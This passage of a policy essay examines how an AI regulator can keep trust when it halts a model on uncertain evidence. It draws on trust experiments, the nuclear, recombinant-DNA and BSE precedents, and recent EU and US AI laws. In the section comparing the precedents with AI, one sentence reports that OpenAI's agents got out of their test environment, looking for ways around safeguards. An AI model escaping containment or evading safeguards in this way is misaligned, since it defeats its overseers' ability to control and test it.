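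On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it was given alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report barely changed when the range was added, but fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the warning.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled their four online experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

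| How the source expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range beside the best estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| An explicit warning in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means there is about a 65% chance that a random person who read the warning would trust the number less than a random person who read the number alone. For an effect of 0.03, the chance would be 51%, close to the 50% expected if the warning made no difference.

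In the fifth experiment, run on the live BBC News website in October 2019, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and the statisticians was not detectably lower.

Later studies mostly agree. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Vague verbal warnings lowered both, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 had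 found no effect in either direction. However, most of the 28 studies used invented communicators, and people may be more forgiving of a fictional agency than of a real one that has just switched off a product they use.

A regulator of frontier AI would also have much more uncertainty to admit. The unemployment range was about 5% either side of the estimate, while the top of the range for the halted model is 2,000 times the bottom. The width may not matter much, since people in the second experiment reacted about the same way when the range was twice as wide. But leaving out the best estimate did matter in the third experiment, which used a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number held up when readers saw the range and the best estimate together, but dropped by about a third of a standard deviation when they saw only the range. When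 experts are as divided as they are over the halted model, the regulator may have no honest best estimate to offer, because the figure depends heavily on how it averages their opinions.

These experiments also concerned facts about the present, so their results apply better to a regulator's test reports than to its forecasts. A regulator can test whether a model is able to carry out a certain cyberattack, but it can only forecast whether criminals will use the model to black out a city.

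People's existing opinions may change how they react to an admission of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found no sign of this in their fourth experiment, on migration figures. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two American experiments, with 600 and 1,001 people, that did. In the first, participants read either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they were not, with or without an admission that the evidence was uncertain. The admission lowered trust when the evidence fitted what people already believed and raised it when it didn't. The second experiment, on extreme weather, had the same result.

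If the experimental results carry over to AI, a regulator that admits doubts about a halt order will lose some trust among people who already fear the model and gain some among those who think the fear is overblown. The company's scientists are in the second group, so candour might help most with the people who have to obey the order. But no participant in the experiments stood to lose a product launch, as the company would.

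### When a confident claim proves wrong

Most studies measure trust immediately after people read a statement. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) also measured it after people read evidence that contradicted the statement. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" drive down infections. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

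The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Both trusted him less after the bad news, but the group that had heard the confident version trusted him 0.34 standard deviations less than the other group. The cautious representative seems to have got credit for warning people that the estimate might change, even though 40% was outside the range he gave. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, also found that admitting uncertainty protects trust. Its 800 participants read a statement from a fictitious health authority that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, which was later overturned.

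A rough calculation shows when caution is better for trust. Suppose an official can state a claim flatly or with a numerical range. If the flat claim holds up, trust in the source is 0.03 standard deviations higher than with the range, the difference in the table. If it fails, trust is 0.34 lower, as in the vaccine experiment. The range is better for trust once the chance of failure is above 0.03/(0.03 + 0.34), or about 8%. For a verbal warning, which lowers trust by 0.21, the break-even chance is about 38%. These figures are only a guide because they come from different experiments and the cautious representative used both a range and words.

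A regulator that halts a model on thin evidence and announces that the model is dangerous will usually be far beyond both thresholds. In the earlier worked example, an official who called a model dangerous every time the regulator overruled the developer's tests would have been wrong 93 times in 100. She would do better to say that the model might be dangerous and that the regulator is halting it to find out.

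This incentive to be candid works only if someone checks the officials' claims. If a regulator permanently bans a model, nobody may ever learn that it was harmless, so officials can exaggerate the danger without being caught. If the regulator halts the model for outside testing instead, the results will expose any exaggeration within weeks.

In *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025) report three experiments in which 2,951 people read that a source had made a serious error about health. Depending on the version, the source was a US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, an outlet hostile to the mainstream, or a neutral outlet. The source that erred lost trust, but its competitors did not gain any, and in several cases people trusted all the sources less. The experiments did not include a regulated company, but they suggest that a regulator's publicized error could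 leave people trusting neither the regulator nor the companies it oversees.

Dawson and colleagues did find one pattern in which sources seemed to compete for trust. The more political people thought a source was, the less they trusted it and the more they trusted its rivals. This is only a correlation, and people may call a source political because they already dislike it. Still, a regulator has reason to worry more about being seen to choose its targets politically than about being known for honest mistakes.

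### When experts disagree in public

People seem to tolerate experts who agree that something is uncertain better than experts who contradict one another. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of claims that aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. Sources were seen as less credible when half the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. *Conflictive Uncertainty* reports a similar result for information about a medicine. Doctors' average credibility score was 62 when the information was ambiguous and 51 when it conflicted, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This difference is much larger than the effect of giving a numerical range. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025)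 combined 43 articles and found smaller effects in the same directions. Ordinary gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (0.09), while a lack of consensus had a slight negative effect (−0.12).

This gives a regulator a reason to be less than honest. If its advisers are split between one in 50 and one in 100,000, it could keep more trust by announcing that "experts agree the risk is uncertain" than by admitting that they contradict each other. That statement might be true, but it would hide that half the advisers think the halt is unnecessary, which the company and the public need to know to challenge the halt. An official who has read this research should still admit the disagreement, partly because the dissenting advisers can talk to journalists.

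Trust in a scientist also depends on who disagrees with them. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 105 Australian students, 110 people recruited online from many countries, and 105 Australians recruited online. Each person read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. On a scale from 0 to 10, all three samples trusted the first scientist 0.5 to 0.7 points less when the critic worked in the relevant field than when the critic did not. Every article included a critic, so the experiments don't show how much trust a scientist loses simply by being contradicted.

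In half the articles, the critic had something to gain, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. The students took some account of this, but in the other two samples it did not increase trust in the first scientist. The third sample did rate the critic himself lower when he had something to gain, at 3.96 rather than 4.95.

A company scientist who attacks a halt order in the press would be this kind of critic, with relevant expertise and shares in the company. Readers may distrust her and still think less of the regulator. Alvin Goldman thought non-experts could use experts' interests to decide whom to believe, but the participants seem to have used them only to judge the person. The articles they read were about neutral subjects such as the flight of birds, though, and people might be more suspicious of a company defending a product.

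### Fair treatment and unwelcome decisions

Trust also depends on how officials treat people. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, is the best-known researcher on procedural justice, the study of how people judge the fairness of decisions that affect them. His main finding is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair, for instance when officials listened, applied the rules evenly and treated them with respect. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Tyler's work to make the very strong claim that people's compliance with almost any legal rule depends most on how the administration or the courts have treated them or someone close to them.

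One difficulty is that people who get what they want tend to think well of the process. Engel illustrates this with his own laboratory experiment. Participants, mostly students, earned money by doing a tedious task and then owed a 30% tax, which went to one of ten listed organisations. The organisation was chosen at random unless they paid to have a vote instead. The more influence a vote gave them, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax.

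Engel and his co-authors concluded that people wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred, although the finding looks like support for fair procedure. Most participants believed, correctly, that others would vote for organisations the participants themselves found acceptable. A regulator can therefore learn little from the experiment about people who have a say but expect to lose. Citizens' assemblies on AI raise the same problem. If members trust the regulator more afterwards, it may be because they like what the assembly recommended, so researchers should ask them again after the regulator has rejected some of the recommendations.

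Procedural justice is harder to apply to companies. Engel's claim, drawn from Tyler, concerns how a person feels she has been treated, but a company's response to an order comes from managers, lawyers, directors and investors, most of whom never meet an official. A safety manager who deals with the same inspectors every month may well respond to courtesy as a taxpayer does, but a board that expects to lose $200 million from a delay also has to weigh that loss. Fair treatment would therefore probably do more to encourage everyday cooperation, such as showing supervisors raw security alerts, than to make a company accept a halt.

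The disputes of June 2026 fit this reading but are weak evidence for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained about the government's process, and both complied anyway. They may have cared about fairness, or they may have expected the public to be more sympathetic to complaints about an unfair process than to complaints about lost sales.

### Trust, compliance and competence

Regulators want public trust partly because they expect people who trust them to cooperate, but the evidence that trust leads to cooperation is mixed. Batteux and colleagues found that people who kept more trust in the government representative were also more willing to be vaccinated. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports experiments that raised people's trust in scientists but had no detectable effect on their health intentions. The interventions were brief, and trust built over years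 may work differently. For a frontier company, fines and lawsuits may also matter more than whether it trusts the officials.

Surveys can show why people say they distrust officials, but not whether those reasons caused the distrust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those (about a fifth of everyone surveyed) felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainty. Some may have been hesitant already and come up with this reason later.

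Polls on who should regulate AI need similar care, because pollsters can't learn why people distrust a regulator from a single question about trust. Earlier research cited by van der Bles and colleagues found that some people took an admission of uncertainty as a sign of honesty, while others took the same admission as a sign of incompetence. Someone who thinks officials are honest but lack the necessary skills would want the regulator to hire better testers, while someone who thinks they are skilled but controlled by the industry would want stricter rules about their links with companies. Both might tell a pollster that they don't trust the government to regulate AI.

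No poll or experiment of this kind can show that a regulator deserves trust. A competent regulator and one that halted models at random could both publish a numerical range, and the public would probably trust them about equally. Only a test of their judgement, such as the one with hidden dangers, would show which regulator was competent.

On Raz's theory, distrust does not cancel a duty to comply. A company that distrusts a competent regulator because of a clumsy press release, without ever looking at its record, still has a duty to obey. If the company has looked hard and found no sign of competence, a poll showing that most of the public trusts the regulator would not resolve its doubts.

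## What earlier regulators of disputed technologies show

AI regulators have ordered so few halts that a company that doubts a regulator's competence can hardly check how past ones turned out. But officials in other fields have given orders while experts disagreed about the danger, and people can now see what those officials knew, what they told the public and how far events proved them right.

### Reactors and the odds of a meltdown

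In the 1960s nobody knew how likely a disaster at an American nuclear power plant was, because there had never been one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, obtained two estimates. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one, based on sparse operating data, allowed for a major accident as often as once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. The other put the chance at no more than one in 100 million a year, 200,000 times lower. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish them.

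In 1972 the agency turned to Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, for a better answer. His main tool was the fault tree, in which an engineer starts with a failure, such as the loss of cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. If she knows how often each part fails, she can calculate how often the whole system should fail, even if it never has. Suppose cooling stops only if two valves both stick, and each sticks once in 100 uses. If the valves fail independently, both stick once in 10,000 uses. But if a fire also disables both once in 1,000 uses, cooling stops about once in 900 uses. A calculation that leaves out such common causes can badly underestimate the risk, even if every number in it is right.

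The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites and gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The study left society to decide how much risk was acceptable. The commission, which had just taken over nuclear regulation, was less restrained and called the study an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risks in its press release.

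Critics disputed the study's figures from both sides. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, published a long attack on the study. The electric utilities' research institute thought the figures were probably too pessimistic, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues on its behalf that they could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most. In 1977 the commission appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study and people who had taken no part in the dispute.

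Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated probabilities of reactor accidents were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They praised the method and blamed thin data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of failures with a common cause. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them properly. They wrote that part of the commission's staff had become defensive, at worst showing a "siege mentality". They had some sympathy for the staff, because a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean anything that anybody wrote to anybody, and the good criticism was lost among the rest.

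People who disagreed about nuclear power still agreed on how little anyone knew. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a divided panel might agree on how little it knows, even if it can't agree on a probability.

On 18 January 1979 the commission's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate reliable. The commission told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the original study. It also forbade staff to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision, though staff could still use them to compare designs.

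Two months later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did order plants to shut down. On 13 March it shut five in the eastern United States because engineers had used an unsound method to calculate whether the pipes would survive an earthquake. Denton, who directed reactor regulation, told a businessman in Maine that the method did not follow "proven and generally accepted engineering practice". Early results from a recalculation had shown overstressed pipes at one plant, and the commission thought it prudent to assume that safety margins at the others were too small until engineers had rechecked them. According to the Fort Myers News-Press's *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), the commission was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions.

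The commission could justify these orders without knowing the chance of a meltdown. It identified a mistake that other engineers would recognise, told the owners what they had to do about it and promised to review the plants quickly so that they could restart. The companies could check the reasoning against standards they already accepted. A regulator of frontier AI could copy the form of the orders, but it has far fewer accepted standards to use.

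On 28 March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, not one of the five, partly melted after a small loss of coolant that the operators made worse. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk was untrustworthy, but it had correctly identified small leaks and human error as important contributors. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the commission was giving both too little attention in its research and regulation. The commission was busy with earthquakes, a danger that was easier to calculate.

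The accident was weaker evidence about the total probability of a core melt. Assuming American power reactors had run for 400 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one melt was about 2% at the central estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It was nearly 10% at one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the published range. The accident counted against the central estimate, but one event could not establish the right figure.

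The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes a former official who said that the commission's withdrawal of support for the study's summary had "a chilling effect on the staff", who became wary of fault trees in general. The Three Mile Island accident rescued the method. Investigators called for more of this kind of analysis, and by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing and for setting inspection priorities. The commission had been right to disown the summary, but its staff seem to have drawn a broader lesson than Lewis and his fellow reviewers intended.

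### Biologists who regulated themselves

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a harmless gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might become dangerous, or whether it could survive outside the laboratory. In 1974 a group of leading researchers under Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend some of these experiments. They also called for a meeting of "involved scientists", according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*.

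About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. Some participants thought the danger was imaginary. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that provisional precautions would become law. Critics outside the meeting, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, thought the research's supporters were risking everyone else's health.

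The participants agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. They combined physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, with biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines with four levels of laboratory security and a list of forbidden experiments. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants. The justification for the rules did not depend on knowing how dangerous the organisms were, because the rules were meant to let researchers find that out while the organisms were contained.

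The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. The standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut, and tests on mice suggested that viral DNA inside bacteria was much less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and within a few years exempted most experiments. The research never caused an epidemic. The precautions may have helped, since the early experiments took place behind the barriers, and it is hard to call the rules a failure when they were strict at first and became looser as the evidence improved.

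People who had no say in the rules had a different complaint. The meeting's organising committee consisted of five scientists, and Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, describes the gathering as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. The scientists had also already set the agenda, which covered how to prevent accidents but largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, even though some members of the public cared most about those issues.

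In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council agreed. The result was close to what the experts had wanted, but they could no longer say that only they were fit to decide.

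### Beef and the fear of alarm

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in British cattle in 1986. Scientists did not know whether people could catch it from beef. The reassuring theory was that it would behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that does not seem to infect humans. But according to an MP's summary of the evidence in Hansard (2001), some officials warned ministers in February 1988 about a possible link with human health.

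In 1988 the government banned cattle feed made from the remains of cattle and sheep and ordered the destruction of sick animals. In 1989 it banned the riskiest offal from human food. These were sensible precautions against a danger that might not exist, and officials could have said so, but they kept telling the public that beef was safe.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. A committee led by the judge Lord Phillips investigated for more than two years. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) reported that over 80 people, most of them young, were dead or thought to be dying. The total in Britain has stayed below 200, far fewer than some scientists feared in the 1990s, but nobody could have known that in 1996.

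Phillips and his colleagues on the BSE Inquiry found that officials had failed to tell people that they now thought it more likely that humans could catch BSE. Someone who read the scientific reports might have worked this out, but a parent buying mince heard only the reassurance. The press report *Whitehall condemned over BSE* quotes the inquiry as describing an approach "whose object was sedation". The inquiry did not conclude that the government had lied, and it found that officials had not concealed the growing knowledge that threw doubt on the scrapie theory. Still, the public felt betrayed when the truth came out, and Hansard (2000) records the inquiry's view that confidence in government statements about risk was "a further casualty of BSE".

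The reassurance also weakened the precautions. BBC News reports that the inquiry found a "lack of rigour" in putting policy into practice, partly because many people believed until early 1996 that there was no threat to human life. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard a minister say that beef is perfectly safe will see little reason to take care to remove every scrap of spinal cord. Similarly, if a regulator orders an AI company to monitor its models while telling everybody that the danger is negligible, the company's staff may treat the monitoring as paperwork.

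The inquiry made two recommendations about uncertainty that apply well beyond food. According to The Independent, it wrote that "uncertainty can justify action", and that advisory committees should not water down their assessments for fear of alarming the public. The government had by then set up the Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis. The agency promised that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", and planned to discuss the inquiry's report at a public board meeting, according to Just Food. Public meetings give outsiders some way to check whether officials keep that promise.

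### Four points of comparison

| | Candour about uncertainty | Readiness to revise | Independence from those regulated | A record outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A published range that was much too narrow | Public withdrawal after an outside review | A separate agency from 1975, still close to the industry | Detailed calculations that were very hard to follow |
| Genetic engineering | Open admission that the risks were guesses | Looser rules from 1978, as evidence came in | Little, since scientists shaped the rules and their funder ran them | Published rules and experiments |
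| BSE | Published facts, but silence about growing doubts | New precautions, but the same reassurance until 1996 | One ministry for both farming and food | Little explanation of official judgement until the inquiry |

The nuclear regulator published a range and the British government released many of its documents, but both still left the public too confident. In each case, most people relied on a summary, either a report's opening pages or a minister's remark, that overstated the certainty of the evidence. A regulator that halts an AI model should therefore take the most care with its press release. The experiments on trust suggest that giving a numerical range would reduce trust only slightly, but the range has to be wide enough to reflect the actual uncertainty.

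The NIH could revise its rules sensibly because they allowed research to continue under controlled conditions. A total ban would have prevented most of the experiments that justified relaxing the rules. A halt for outside testing has the same advantage over a ban. But revision can also go wrong. If companies expect rules only to loosen, they may treat each one as a formality and wait for it to be relaxed. A regulator that fears embarrassment may also drop a useful method because of one bad number, as the nuclear staff nearly did.

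Independence matches the outcomes much less closely. The biologists were the least independent from the people they regulated, and their rules have the best reputation. The British agriculture ministry had an obvious conflict of interest, yet the inquiry found that it had not favoured farmers over consumers. Its officials seem to have misled the public mainly because they feared panic and did not really believe in the danger. In the United States, Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1975, but officials kept their old habits. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quotes a serving commissioner of the new agency who still thought it was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

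Still, the biologists may have been lucky. If the modified bacteria had proved dangerous, people would remember Asilomar as the meeting at which scientists gave themselves permission to continue. Independence also matters because citizens have less reason to believe a regulator with close ties to an industry when it says a danger is small, even if the regulator is correct.

A checkable record helped even when the work was bad. Rasmussen's team published its numbers, so critics could challenge them and Lewis and his colleagues could show what was wrong. Outsiders could not check a minister's private doubts. Raz's knowability condition depends on records of this kind. Companies and citizens learned more about the nuclear regulator from its public retraction than they could have from another reassurance.

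### How far the cases carry over to frontier AI

The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster. The Reactor Safety Study took three years and the Lewis review took another, but reactor designs changed slowly enough for both to remain relevant. The biologists' pause lasted about eight months. A frontier AI company may release several models in that time, so a careful review of one could describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by reviewing things that change more slowly, such as a company's monitoring and its procedures for stopping a test.

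AI companies also hold more of the relevant knowledge than industry did in the earlier cases. Biologists at universities published their methods, and the British government had its own veterinary laboratories. The nuclear industry was more secretive, but the commission could draw on national laboratories whose staff understood reactors well. Someone doing Harold Lewis's job for AI would depend on a few companies for much of the data.

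The lack of precedent for an AI catastrophe sets AI apart from earlier technologies less than it seems to. No commercial reactor of the type Rasmussen studied had melted down, and no one had ever caught BSE, when officials had to judge those risks. But Rasmussen's team could count failures of parts such as pumps, whereas people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no agreed list of parts whose failures would add up to one. Unlike pumps, AI agents can also look for ways around safeguards, as OpenAI's agents in effect did when they got out of their test environment. The BSE case shows the danger of using a convenient comparison in place of missing evidence. Officials relied on evidence about scrapie, a sheep disease with a long history, but it was a poor guide to whether BSE could infect people.

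Three cases could not establish a general rule even if AI resembled them more closely. A regulator can be strong or weak on each of the four points in the table, which gives 16 possible combinations, and three cases cover at most three. The cases also differ in the size of the danger, the country, the decade and the amount of money at stake, so nobody can say how much any one feature mattered. They are well known partly because something went wrong or because scientists liked the story, whereas a food agency that told people the truth about a minor risk would probably not have been the subject of a 16-volume inquiry.

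Other cases would have suggested other lessons. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety, which spared many American children the birth defects it caused elsewhere. In 1976 American officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived, and stopped after reports that some recipients had developed a paralysing illness. Kelsey and the officials both acted before the evidence was complete, so a historian who picked only one case could make acting early look either wise or reckless.

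## What the laws and institutions of 2024 to 2026 show

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because a 1938 law made drug companies submit evidence of safety and let the FDA ask for more. No American official has a similar standing power over frontier AI. European officials have had something close to it since 2 August 2026, while American states mostly just require companies to publish their plans and report accidents.

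### Europe's steps from suspicion to recall

The European Union's AI Act puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of supervising companies that supply general-purpose models. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, try to make their own models fail, and report serious incidents.

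Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Office can start by demanding documents, provided it states its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If these are not enough, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. *Article 93* then lets the Commission "request" that a company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are in effect commands, because a company that refuses one risks a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

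The Act requires stronger evidence for more burdensome measures, except for recalls. A panel of scientists can trigger an investigation if it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, but the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such test for a recall, which must only be "necessary and appropriate". European courts expect measures to be proportionate, so the Commission probably could not recall a model on mere suspicion, but a company cannot tell from the article how much evidence would be enough.

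A company can also offer its own remedy during talks with the Office, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This is a sensible way to regulate companies that know more than the officials do, provided that the officials can judge whether a remedy is adequate.

The expert advice comes mainly from the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which *Article 90* requires it to justify with facts and reasons. The procedure in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* also requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes if every seat is full. This prevents the most pessimistic expert from triggering an investigation alone. But if 25 members suspect a danger and 35 don't, the panel sends no alert,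 though the Office can still investigate on its own initiative.

Panel members must be independent of AI companies, but that does not settle who counts as an expert. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names the chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on catastrophic risk. His appointment does not make the 60-member panel one-sided, but a company could fairly ask how many of the other members are sceptical of catastrophic risk.

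Companies have much better protection under the Act than Anthropic had when it received the June letter. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings and let the company respond, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* adds that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. These protections take time, so the Commission seems unlikely to use the whole sequence to stop a launch due next week.

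In practice, the Office has mostly requested information. The first requests went out on 24 August according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. He also summarises an open letter's complaint that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The unit that would check those declarations had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday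 with a 36-person team*.

The Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, including Meta, which refused in 2025. The Commission's authority over Meta therefore has to come from the elected politicians who passed the Act, or from the Commission's competence, of which there is very little record so far.

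### From California's veto to disclosure laws

California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message objected that it selected models by their size and cost, which might reassure the public while smaller, specialised models caused harm. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he called for rules based on evidence of what AI can do. But he wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

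Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Their 2025 report favoured openness, incident reporting and outside checks, and he signed SB 53 a few months later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

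SB 53 still uses training computation, the kind of measure Newsom had criticised, to decide which models it covers. This is more defensible than it looks, because the quality of the measure matters less when the duty is light. Wrongly covering a harmless model under SB 53 creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas wrongly subjecting it to a halt order would prevent the developer from releasing it.

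New York's lawmakers made a similar retreat. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Officials enforcing the original ban would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, which experts dispute, but they can enforce the reporting duty by checking dates.

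Some lawmakers have tried to bring in private experts. SB 315 in Illinois provides for outside audits of frontier developers. In its original form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors.

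Relying on auditors can save a state from having to hire hundreds of engineers, but someone still has to decide which auditors are competent. A register helps the public find out who did an audit and who is responsible if it was bad, but it does little to establish competence if anyone can join. Deciding who may certify matters more when certification gives companies a defence against lawsuits, because a careless company would then benefit greatly from a lenient certifier.

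### A White House pledge and an unfinished federal law

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended. This standard is weak if the designers' aims are undemanding. It also avoids the expert dispute about how dangerous AI is, because an auditor can check a system against its specification without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

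Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the defence department; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. El Cronista notes that the announcement gave the Force no authority to enforce the accord, which seems not to be legally binding anyway.

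The Force has at least set dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board should also review compliance by 31 January. But each company hires its own auditor, and there is no order that anyone could appeal. The auditors' findings would also have to be public to help anyone else judge whether a company had kept its word.

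The administration has been inconsistent about how much power government should have. In February it opposed a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes a letter in which the administration said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Four months later it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter that didn't specify the danger. It is hard to see how officials can know enough about AI to justify a recall if they think it is too poorly understood to justify a reporting rule.

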